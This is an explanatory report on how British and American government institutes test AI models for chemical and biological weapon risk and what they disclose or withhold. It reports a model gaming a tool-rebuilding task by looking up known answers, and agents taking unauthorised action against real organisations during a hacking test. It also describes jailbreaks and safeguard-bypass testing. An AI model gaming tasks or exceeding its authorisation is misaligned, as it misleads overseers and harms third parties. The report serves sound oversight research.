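# What Governments Disclose and Withhold When They Test AI for Chemical and Biological Risk

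## What government institutes test, and what a report could reveal

Several governments now run public bodies that test advanced AI models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, for dangerous abilities such as helping a person make or use a chemical or biological weapon. Specialists call a test for this ability a chem-bio evaluation. Britain and the United States have each had a testing body since late 2023. Both test unreleased models, which they rely on companies to provide voluntarily, and neither has published all its findings. People disagree about how much they should publish. A full report would let outside scientists check the work, but it might also give a would-be attacker a set of hard questions with expert-approved answers.

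### The two institutes and their access to models

At a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced an AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers gave it three jobs in the department's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): to test advanced models, to do research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. They listed biological and chemical science among the first areas to test. They also specified that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify systems as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

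The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged its parent department with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100 and its public funding at £360 million.

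Companies voluntarily show the UK institute their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel them, and that its early access has been under threat. A day later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Still, in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability, according to The New York Times. But the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models.

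The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. The US institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), kept the agreements voluntary and told the centre to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks that include biosecurity and chemical weapons.

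Eleven months later, in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow testing in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, and has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

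AI testing may be becoming less voluntary in the United States than in the United Kingdom. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government access to frontier models, the most advanced ones, for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finished a voluntary framework for these tests in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose much of its access to frontier models.

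### The kinds of test

It would be unsafe to test whether a model helps people make weapons by having them make one, so evaluators test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skills. They then have to show that the stand-ins are good ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains this and most of the institute's methods.

The simplest kind of test is a question set, in which a model answers a list of questions and a grader marks the answers. A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. The questions are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge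 could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. Models that flagged a question as possibly dual-use usually still answered it, which surprised Scale's research lead.

Other tests come closer to laboratory work. In a protocol-writing task, the model has to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Evaluators pick a procedure that is safe to ask about but shares some difficulties with a dangerous one, and specialists check the model's protocol for missing steps and mistakes. A troubleshooting question describes what a scientist did and saw when a procedure went wrong, and the model has to find the fault. These questions are useful because much of what good laboratory workers know never gets into textbooks, so a model that can only repeat textbooks should do badly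 on them.

In an agent task, the model works through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The UK institute's hacking tests of this kind score the model on whether it reaches a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A chem-bio agent task is more like a computational biologist's work, which involves gathering data, running scientific software and dealing with errors along the way.

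In uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with ordinary tools such as internet search, often assigning people to the two groups at random. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether a model changes what a person can do. They are also slow and need careful design, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that they cannot cover every subject of concern. Laboratory checks test whether the model's instructions work. Someone follows a protocol that the model wrote at a real bench, using harmless materials.

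The institute also uses expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model in open-ended conversation. Sometimes they follow a fixed scenario, and sometimes they start with only a broad goal and see how much the model helps them achieve it. They usually try each scenario once, so the result is more like an expert's account than a measurement.

Some of these methods take much more time and work than others, so the institute sketched a way to use them in stages. Automated tests come first and take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to another one to two weeks of manual work. If that also raises concern, full red teaming follows, sometimes with an uplift study, and takes several more weeks. Run one after another, the three stages could easily use up the 30 days in Trump's order. The automated tests are therefore the most likely to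 be finished before a release, but the institute warns against making strong claims from them alone, because they do not mirror how people use AI.

### Scores, baselines and elicitation

A score is the share of questions a model gets right, or the points it earns under a rubric, which lists what a full or partial answer must contain. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark. Open-ended questions give a fuller picture of ability but need a rubric clear enough for the grader, usually another language model, to apply. At the UK institute, subject specialists write the rubrics, and staff calibrate the automatic grader against marks from human experts.

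A score means little without something to compare it with. A model's score of 67% on a chemistry test would be alarming if specialists averaged 40% on the same questions, but much less so if they averaged 95%. The specialists' score, called the expert baseline, can change a lot depending on choices such as how long they have, whether they may search the internet and whether they are rewarded for doing well. If the concern is an amateur attacker, novices may be a better comparison.

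Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into bringing out a model's full ability. It includes rewording prompts, adjusting settings, training the model further on similar tasks, giving it tools and getting round its safeguards. A model that refuses every question scores zero, whatever it knows. The AI Security Institute admitted that its elicitation was still far from matching what a determined attacker could manage, so its scores may be too low. Scores can also be too high if evaluators practise on the same tasks they later use for the test, so the institute keeps the two sets separate.

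### Seven layers of a report

A finished evaluation leaves behind a stack of information. A government can publish or withhold it layer by layer:

1. Test items and answer keys, meaning the questions or tasks themselves and the correct answers.
2. Grading rules, including the rubrics, who or what did the marking, and how often graders agreed.
3. Elicitation and method, meaning the prompts, tools, time and attempts, and whether safeguards were on or off.
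4. Scores and uncertainty, including the margin of error and the expert baseline.
5. Model names and versions.
6. The conclusion about risk.
7. The fact that a test took place.

The first six layers match an existing checklist well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chem-bio question sets, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It is mainly for AI companies, whose reports often leave out basic details of method, but most of it would suit a government report just as well.

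Their checklist shows that a report can disclose part of a layer. They ask for the number of test items and one example with a model's response, far less than the whole set. They ask for the average score along with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. For each conclusion, they ask what result would have shown it to be wrong.

The method layer is easy to overlook, and McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why it matters. OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a public set of questions about laboratory protocols, but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know this and compared the new score with older ProtocolQA scores would be comparing two different tests. McCaslin and colleagues also note that a low score can come from a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody tried hard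 enough to break. A reader cannot tell which without the third layer.

Their list has no entry for the seventh layer because a standard for reports assumes that a report exists, and governments do not have to publish one. NIST announced that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but the total alone does not show which model went through which test. A model's name can also be withheld when the test itself is described. Reporters from The New York Times watched the UK institute's red team get a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon, and the newspaper agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot.

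### Two hazards and four reasons

The usual vocabulary for the dangers of publishing comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Suppose a hobbyist discovers that a certain bicycle lock opens when tapped in the right spot, and posts a video of the trick. Owners who see the video can replace their locks, but thieves can use the trick to steal bicycles.

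An attention hazard is a type of information hazard in which the harm comes from pointing people towards an idea, even if every detail is already public. Suppose the video has sat unwatched on an old forum for years, and then a newspaper names the brand in a headline without describing the trick. Thieves who read it now know which lock to look up. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to search through, and a hint about which are promising saves a lot of searching.

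The two ideas apply to different layers. An answer key to a troubleshooting question could be an information hazard in the plainest sense, because it contains technical know-how. A report that ranked models by how much they help with dangerous work could be an attention hazard, even though a model's name contains no know-how.

Governments and companies withhold parts of an evaluation for four reasons. They want to prevent misuse of this kind by attackers, protect the test from AI developers whose models might train on the questions, protect company secrets from commercial rivals, and protect classified knowledge from foreign states. More than one reason can apply to the same page. An institute might withhold an answer key both to stop attackers from studying it and to keep it out of the next model's training data.

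## What the UK institute has published and held back

The UK institute, AISI, has published its own chemical and biological results only a handful of times, and it has not become steadily more open. In its May 2024 results, readers could follow a single model from one test to the next under a pseudonym. They cannot do this for any model in the much larger December 2025 report, which covers more than 30. In 2026 the institute regularly named models and gave their scores in its reports on hacking, but it published almost nothing comparable on chemistry and biology.

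### The rules of February 2024

The institute set its rules on secrecy before it had many results. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) dates from three months after the launch, when the institute had about two dozen researchers. The institute wrote that it keeps the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It planned to publish only a selection of results, with restrictions on anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

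The institute did not say who might manipulate the tests, but AI developers are the most likely candidates. A company that knew the questions could train its model to score well, or to score badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, where a high score indicates risk. People more often worry that an attacker might learn from chem-bio tests. The word "sensitive" could also cover that worry, but the institute did not state it explicitly until nearly two years later.

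The same document contains the institute's first biology result. Its researchers tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. They did not name the models, print a sample question, give a human score or a margin of error, or explain how they marked the answers. Readers can see that models improved quickly, but cannot tell whether 60% is a good score.

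AISI also reported that chatbots and web search mostly gave people the same level of information, though a chatbot could sometimes coach a user through a problem in a way that a search engine could not. Chatbots were also often wrong, which could leave a novice worse off. The institute said quantitative evidence supported these findings, but gave no figures for the comparison with web search. It named chemistry alongside biology as a priority for testing but reported no chemistry results.

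### Five colours in May 2024

AISI published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul. It had run the tests in April on publicly available models, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. It called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said only that major laboratories had released them. Outsiders did not know which models they were or whether the institute had access to the latest versions, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

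All five models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The format is still worth a close look because the institute has not since published, on its own, an equally detailed account of how individual chatbots answer chem-bio questions.

Experts wrote the test's more than 600 questions for the institute, which kept them private. The questions fell into four areas. Basic biology covered textbook material, while advanced biology and advanced chemistry required knowledge from particular research papers or from laboratory experience. The fourth, automating biology, covered using laboratory robots or paying outside laboratories to do the work. Some questions were phrased as a novice with misconceptions might ask them, and others as an expert in a hurry might.

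The institute then gave the questions to people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each answer. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question in chemistry and in automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered a share of the questions. The models answered every question five times, and the institute averaged the results.

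Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers significantly more often than the experts (p < 0.001). Green did slightly worse than the experts, though the statistical evidence for this was much weaker (p < 0.05). Purple beat the experts on advanced biology questions that asked for ideas, because it combined very specific knowledge with some creativity. Models did worse than the experts on questions about programming laboratory robots, where they sometimes made up function names.

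AISI also published data on how reliable its grading was. Its automatic grader accepted answers that human graders had marked incorrect less than 1% of the time, but it was much less reliable at judging which answers were partly correct. The institute measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.8 between human graders but only 0.52 between the humans and the automatic grader. Yellow fell short on partial answers, where the automatic grader was least reliable, so readers have a reason to doubt its result that the scores alone would not have given them.

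For the hacking tests in the same post, the institute used 95 puzzles that anyone can download and ten private ones of its own. Models did about equally well on both, which suggests that the public solutions had not leaked into their training data, a problem called contamination. An outsider could rerun most of the hacking test but none of the chem-bio test, because every chem-bio question was private.

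The institute covered chemistry in one panel of a chart. The two topics it singled out for comment, ideas for experiments and code for robots, were both in biology. Overall, it concluded that people could use the models to get expert-level knowledge of both sciences, but it declined to call any model "safe" or "unsafe". It sent each developer detailed findings on that developer's own model, while everyone else saw the results only as colours in the chart.

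### The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025

Over the next year and a half, the institute published more about how it tests chemistry and biology than about what it found. The main exceptions were two reports on named models, published jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024. That autumn and winter, the institute also published online guides to writing question sets and grading long laboratory protocols. By publishing them, it loosened the February rule about confidential methods.

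AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed on 18 December 2025. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then mostly shared its results inside government and with AI companies, but AI was developing so quickly that the public needed evidence too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report was also meant to strengthen transparency, build trust and improve public understanding.

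The report covers two years of testing on more than 30 systems. AISI pooled the results and wrote, "We do not label specific models or companies." Its charts show the highest score any model had reached by each date. AISI dated each model by its first release, even though it had tested later versions of some models from before 2025. A high score shown in early 2024 may therefore belong to a version released some months later.

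The institute used two private question sets, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. It did not explain how these relate to the 600 questions of 2024. The human experts scored 48% on chemistry and 38% on biology. They were PhD holders or professionals whom the institute considered equivalent, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about weapons treaties and little about laboratory technique, so how impressive it is to beat the experts depends on their mix of backgrounds, which the institute did not give.

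It reported the models' results relative to these baselines. In 2022 the best models scored 40% below the experts on biology. Models first overtook the biologists at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored 60% above them. These figures are percentages of the experts' score, not percentage points.

For chemistry, the institute wrote that performance was "quickly catching up" and showed the number only as a line on the chart. It did not say whether models were catching up with human chemists or with their own stronger performance in biology. In the heading of its accompanying post, AISI made the bolder claim that models had far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both sciences, but in the paragraph below it made that claim only for biology.

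**Protocols.** Models wrote instructions for three laboratory procedures, all in dual-use biology. Automatic graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant that it lacked at least one essential component. The first models to write feasible protocols appeared in late 2024. The institute then had people try some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. It did not report how many they tried or how many worked.

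In an uplift study, non-experts used either frontier models or the internet alone to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group as in the internet-only group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The institute did not give the two success rates, the number of participants or the models they used.

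Human experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By the time of the report, every frontier model that the institute tested could do so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. The institute illustrated that figure with the 44% biology baseline.

**Images.** The institute also tested whether models could give advice from a photograph, because a novice in a laboratory may not know how to describe a problem in words. The questions covered things like spotting colonies in a petri dish or reading an instrument. Models first outperformed the experts in mid-2025. The experts had scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions. The institute did not disclose the underlying tasks, calling them "anonymised tasks".

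**Biological design.** The institute tested whether models could design plasmids, the small circular pieces of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. Models had become able to find the right sequences in online databases even when the instructions didn't specify them, but they still struggled to put the pieces in the right order. The report included no chemistry test of this kind.

**Laboratory studies.** This is the least detailed part of the report, and arguably the most important. The institute wrote that in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not describe the tasks, say how many people took part, or report how novices did without a model. Without that comparison, the finding does not show that the model helped. Those who used the model more may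 have succeeded because they were more persistent. The institute said it hoped to publish more of this research.

**Safeguards.** The institute also tested how hard it is to get past the protections that stop models from answering dangerous biology questions. An expert needed ten minutes to find a method that worked on nearly all of them with one model, and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The report calls them only Model A and Model B. Withholding the names makes sense here, because an attacker could use them to pick the weaker model.

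AISI was more forthcoming about how it measured uncertainty. It ran each task 10 times on each model, or 20 times for the image questions, and calculated a success rate for each task. It then divided the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The resulting error bar shows how much a model's average might change if the institute had chosen other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors from a weak human baseline or careless grading. The institute also warned that it might be underestimating what models can do, because it often could not train them further and did not let them use as much computing power as possible.

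The institute gave different reasons for the two kinds of information it withheld from the report. It held back details of its "high-risk" tasks and the methods behind them to prevent misuse, a reason it had not given in February 2024. It did not define "high-risk", so readers cannot tell which results come from tasks it has described in full. It wrote that it left out names because the report was meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. It did not claim that the names would help an attacker.

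### Two posts in October 2026

The institute promised regular editions of the Trends Report. By 25 November 2026, eleven months later, the list of posts on AISI's website did not include a second edition. The list had about 40 posts from 2026, two of them under the heading of chemistry and biology. Both came out on 26 October, and neither reports how well a chatbot answers dangerous questions.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) evaluates a way to make biological AI models safer by leaving the most dangerous data out of their training. Scientists use these specialised models to predict and design proteins, and developers often release them for anyone to download. The institute found that the filtering works and does little damage to a model's other abilities, but someone who downloads the model may be able to undo it with further training.

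The second post is AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Some developers publish a paper about a biological AI tool but keep the tool private, sometimes to prevent misuse. The institute wanted to know whether a general-purpose AI model could rebuild such a tool from the paper. Models rebuilt some functions of the simpler tools. Staff from the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio wrote the underlying paper, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). It is by far the most open thing the institute has published on biology since the joint reports of 2024.

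Muthupandiyan and colleagues named the four AI models they tested: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. They also named a fifth, Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. They published the scores of all 72 attempts, with averages, standard deviations and costs. They included example prompts and described how they scored the results.

On the hardest of the three tools, which generates protein structures, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was about as good as the original tool's. Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked the output and found that the model had not built the tool. It had submitted a list of known proteins and looked up the answers. Without this detail, readers who saw only a chart of best scores so far could seriously misread the result as a major success.

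The missing details again concern chemistry. The paper names two of the three tools, both well-known protein models. The third designs small molecules, and the paper calls it only "CMD". Muthupandiyan and colleagues withheld its name because of commercial sensitivity, not weapons risk, and left out the date of the tool's own paper so that readers could not identify it.

*ReproBAIT*, a 2026 chem-bio publication, gives scores for named models, but they measure skill at building software. The institute has published no 2026 figure for how much a named model knows about dangerous biology or chemistry, or how far it would help a novice. It seems to have such findings, though. In the post about the rebuilding experiment, AISI said its chem-bio team assesses how far advanced models may enable harmful capabilities and shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied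 governments.

A company that has received the institute's findings could describe some of them in its system card, the long document on testing and safety that developers usually release with a new model. The company would then choose what the public learns about its own product.

A lack of published results can also mean that there was no test. In September 2026 there were reports that the institute would not get access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute still tested an unreleased OpenAI model in November. But a missing chem-bio result for a new model could now mean either that the institute tested the model and kept the result private or that it never received the model.

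### The contrast with hacking

The institute used to treat hacking and biology alike. In May 2024 colours stood in for model names in both subjects, and the Trends Report pooled results in both. In 2026 the institute began to treat them differently. Posts listed by AISI evaluate the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, all named in the titles. Another post compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, with the leading private models and puts them four to seven months behind. The Trends Report avoided such comparisons between developers.

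The fullest example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

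AISI published a technical report with the results and disclosed that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not see the same behaviour. It also gave the dates on which it tested the unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra, 10 to 13 November. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking ability, and the institute said that its results supported the rating, Constantin reported. There is no public chem-bio equivalent in which the institute tests a named model and agrees or disagrees with the developer's rating.

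The institute has also disclosed failures in its own testing. In 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. It later published an investigation identifying the model as Mythos 5.

The institute does not appear to have explained publicly why it treats the two subjects so differently. One plausible reason is that readers can act on hacking reports. In its post on Mythos Preview, AISI told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Readers worried about biological weapons have no comparable list of precautions to follow.

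But that can only partly explain the difference, because naming a model has the same drawback in both subjects. A criminal who reads the December report learns that two named OpenAI models can break into a well-secured network. The institute evidently decided that publishing this was worth the risk, perhaps because the public versions have safeguards. Public chatbots also have safeguards against biological misuse, and the Trends Report describes these as among the strongest that companies have built. The difference therefore probably has to do with how bad the worst outcome would be, or with what companies and security officials will agree to.

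### The record, layer by layer

The table shows how much of each of the seven layers of a report the institute disclosed in its own publications. "Part" means that it disclosed some of a layer, such as the number and subject of the questions without the questions themselves. The table leaves out the joint reports with the US institute and the post on protein models, which describes a safeguard test. Biology and chemistry have separate rows, and the hacking report is included for comparison.

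| Publication | Test items | Grading | Method | Scores | Model names | Conclusion about risk | Fact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, approach, February 2024: biology | Part | No | No | Part | No | Part | Yes |
| AISI, approach, February 2024: chemistry | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AISI, results, May 2024: biology | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Colours only | Part | Yes |
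| AISI, results, May 2024: chemistry | Part | Yes | Part | Chart only | Colours only | Part | Yes |
| AISI, Trends Report, December 2025: biology | Part | Part | Part | Best model only | No | Part | Total only |
| AISI, Trends Report, December 2025: chemistry | Part | Part | Part | Mostly chart only | No | Part | Total only |
| Muthupandiyan and colleagues, October 2026: protein tools | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
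| Muthupandiyan and colleagues, October 2026: chemistry tool | Part, tool unnamed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI, Zero Energy, December 2026: hacking | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

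## How US reporting moved from named models to a halt

The US was at first more open than the UK. In late 2024 the US institute, now the US centre, helped publish biology scores for two named American models. It does not appear to have published another separate biology score for an American model since. Its own reports have covered Chinese models and include little on biology and even less on chemistry. In June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports on models.

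### Two joint reports in 2024

The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published a joint report on it that November. In December they published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1. Both models are obsolete, but the reports are still probably the fullest public account of how the US government tested the biology skills of an American model.

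Both reports named the model in the title and compared it with other named models. For biology, the US testers used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions from the research nonprofit FutureHouse about ordinary laboratory work, such as interpreting DNA sequences, planning a cloning experiment or finding the mistake in a protocol. LAB-Bench includes ProtocolQA, which OpenAI later adapted for o3. The Sonnet report also compared the models' scores with those of human experts. Sonnet mostly did worse than the experts. It was strongest on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and it improved when the testers gave it biology software.

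Most of LAB-Bench is public, so an outside scientist could rerun much of this test, unlike the UK institute's. But the public questions may have been in a model's training data, so a good score might reflect memorization.

The larger gap is that the questions tested skills, such as planning a cloning experiment, that are useful in thousands of harmless projects and a few dangerous ones. The institutes did not say how much either model would help with the dangerous projects. They presented the results as a snapshot and did not judge whether the models were safe. Neither report had a chemistry section or an uplift study.

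### Three reports on Chinese models

After the centre was renamed in June 2025, its published assessments turned to China, partly because it was instructed to do so. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first such report in September 2025.

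The centre ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones through 19 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that the Chinese models lagged on performance, cost and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the result as "American AI dominates". NIST announced no separate finding on chemistry or biology. The most relevant test measured how models respond to openly malicious requests when the user adds a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, but NIST did not break these figures down by subject in the announcement.

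The second report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, including natural sciences. The science score came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research problems in the same subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on the first and 74% on the second, compared with 96% and 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each figure combines all three subjects, and neither test covers weapons.

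The report was also useful as a check on a developer's claims about its own model. DeepSeek's figures put the model about two months behind the American leaders, but the centre's tests, some of them private, put it about eight months behind. The centre has published no similar check on any developer's claims about chemical or biological risk.

### What the GLM-5.2 report measured

The third report covers GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the only biology test in the three reports that concerns misuse, and the test is easy to misread.

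The centre put "sensitive biological queries" to each model and recorded how often it fully complied, as judged by other AI models. It also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained by counting keywords from a list written for each question. It then repeated the test with a public jailbreak. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. Jailbreaking often made its answers less detailed.

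The centre specified that the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". A model that gave fluent but wrong answers containing the right keywords could therefore look more dangerous than a model that could answer correctly but refused. The results show which models refuse, but not which could teach someone to do harm.

For an open-weight model, refusals matter less than what the model knows, because users can remove them. The centre itself warned that anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do this with further training or a technique called abliteration. The report has no figure for how much the model knows about dangerous biology.

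The centre tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters the company runs around the model to catch dangerous questions. It tested the Chinese models without extra filters, as they would behave for someone running them at home. The results give a fair picture of what each kind of user faces, but they are not a like-for-like comparison of the models.

Much of the usual detail is also missing. The centre said its hacking safeguards test had 30 questions, but it did not give the number for the biology test or describe any sample biology questions. It showed the biology results in a bar chart but not in the table of scores. There was no equivalent test for chemistry, which again appears only within the general science scores.

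### American models as yardsticks

All three reports name American companies' models and give their scores. The GLM-5.2 report includes scores for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, but uses them to measure how far behind the Chinese model was. The centre has not published a comparable report of its own on an American model.

| Report | Biology | Chemistry | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
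| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 (joint) | Scores on research skills | None | Subject of the report |
| o1, December 2024 (joint) | Scores on research skills | None | Subject of the report |
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | No separate result announced | No separate result announced | Comparison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Only within general science scores | Only within general science scores | Comparison |
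| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Refusals and detail, plus general science scores | Only within general science scores | Comparison |

The imbalance has a practical cause. The centre could download the Chinese models and test them on its own servers without anyone's permission. But it gets early access to American models through voluntary agreements, and a company that disliked seeing its results published could stop cooperating. The Action Plan also encouraged the imbalance by telling the centre to publish on Chinese models.

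The centre plainly could have learned more than it published. For the general capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it used versions of the three American models with the outer filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. An evaluator would want the same access for a serious biology test. It is not public whether the centre ran one on these models.

### The TRAINS taskforce

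If it did, the work may have gone through another channel. On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet report, the US institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. The founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covered chemical and biological security, nuclear security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members planned to build new tests together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

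The national laboratories matter here because they employ people who work on weapons problems and are cleared to know the classified answers. These specialists can judge whether a model's response would really help, which few university scientists could do or would be allowed to do. Their findings are hard to publish for the same reason, since an answer key written by cleared specialists may be classified.

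The public has the taskforce's announcement, membership and list of subjects, but the taskforce does not appear to have published any test results, or even a count of the models it has examined. The centre's current remit, given on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes leading unclassified evaluations and working with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on others. So some chem-bio findings would probably have stayed secret even if nobody had told the centre to stop publishing.

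### From the May agreements to the June halt

In May 2026 the centre seemed to be growing. On the 5th it signed its three new agreements with companies, a step that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

Four weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mostly about hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is one of a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity, and it treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

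Section 3(a) of the order requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. Section 3(b) calls for the voluntary framework for early access, and the order does not classify that framework. The published accounts of the order do not mention any classified benchmark for chemistry or biology.

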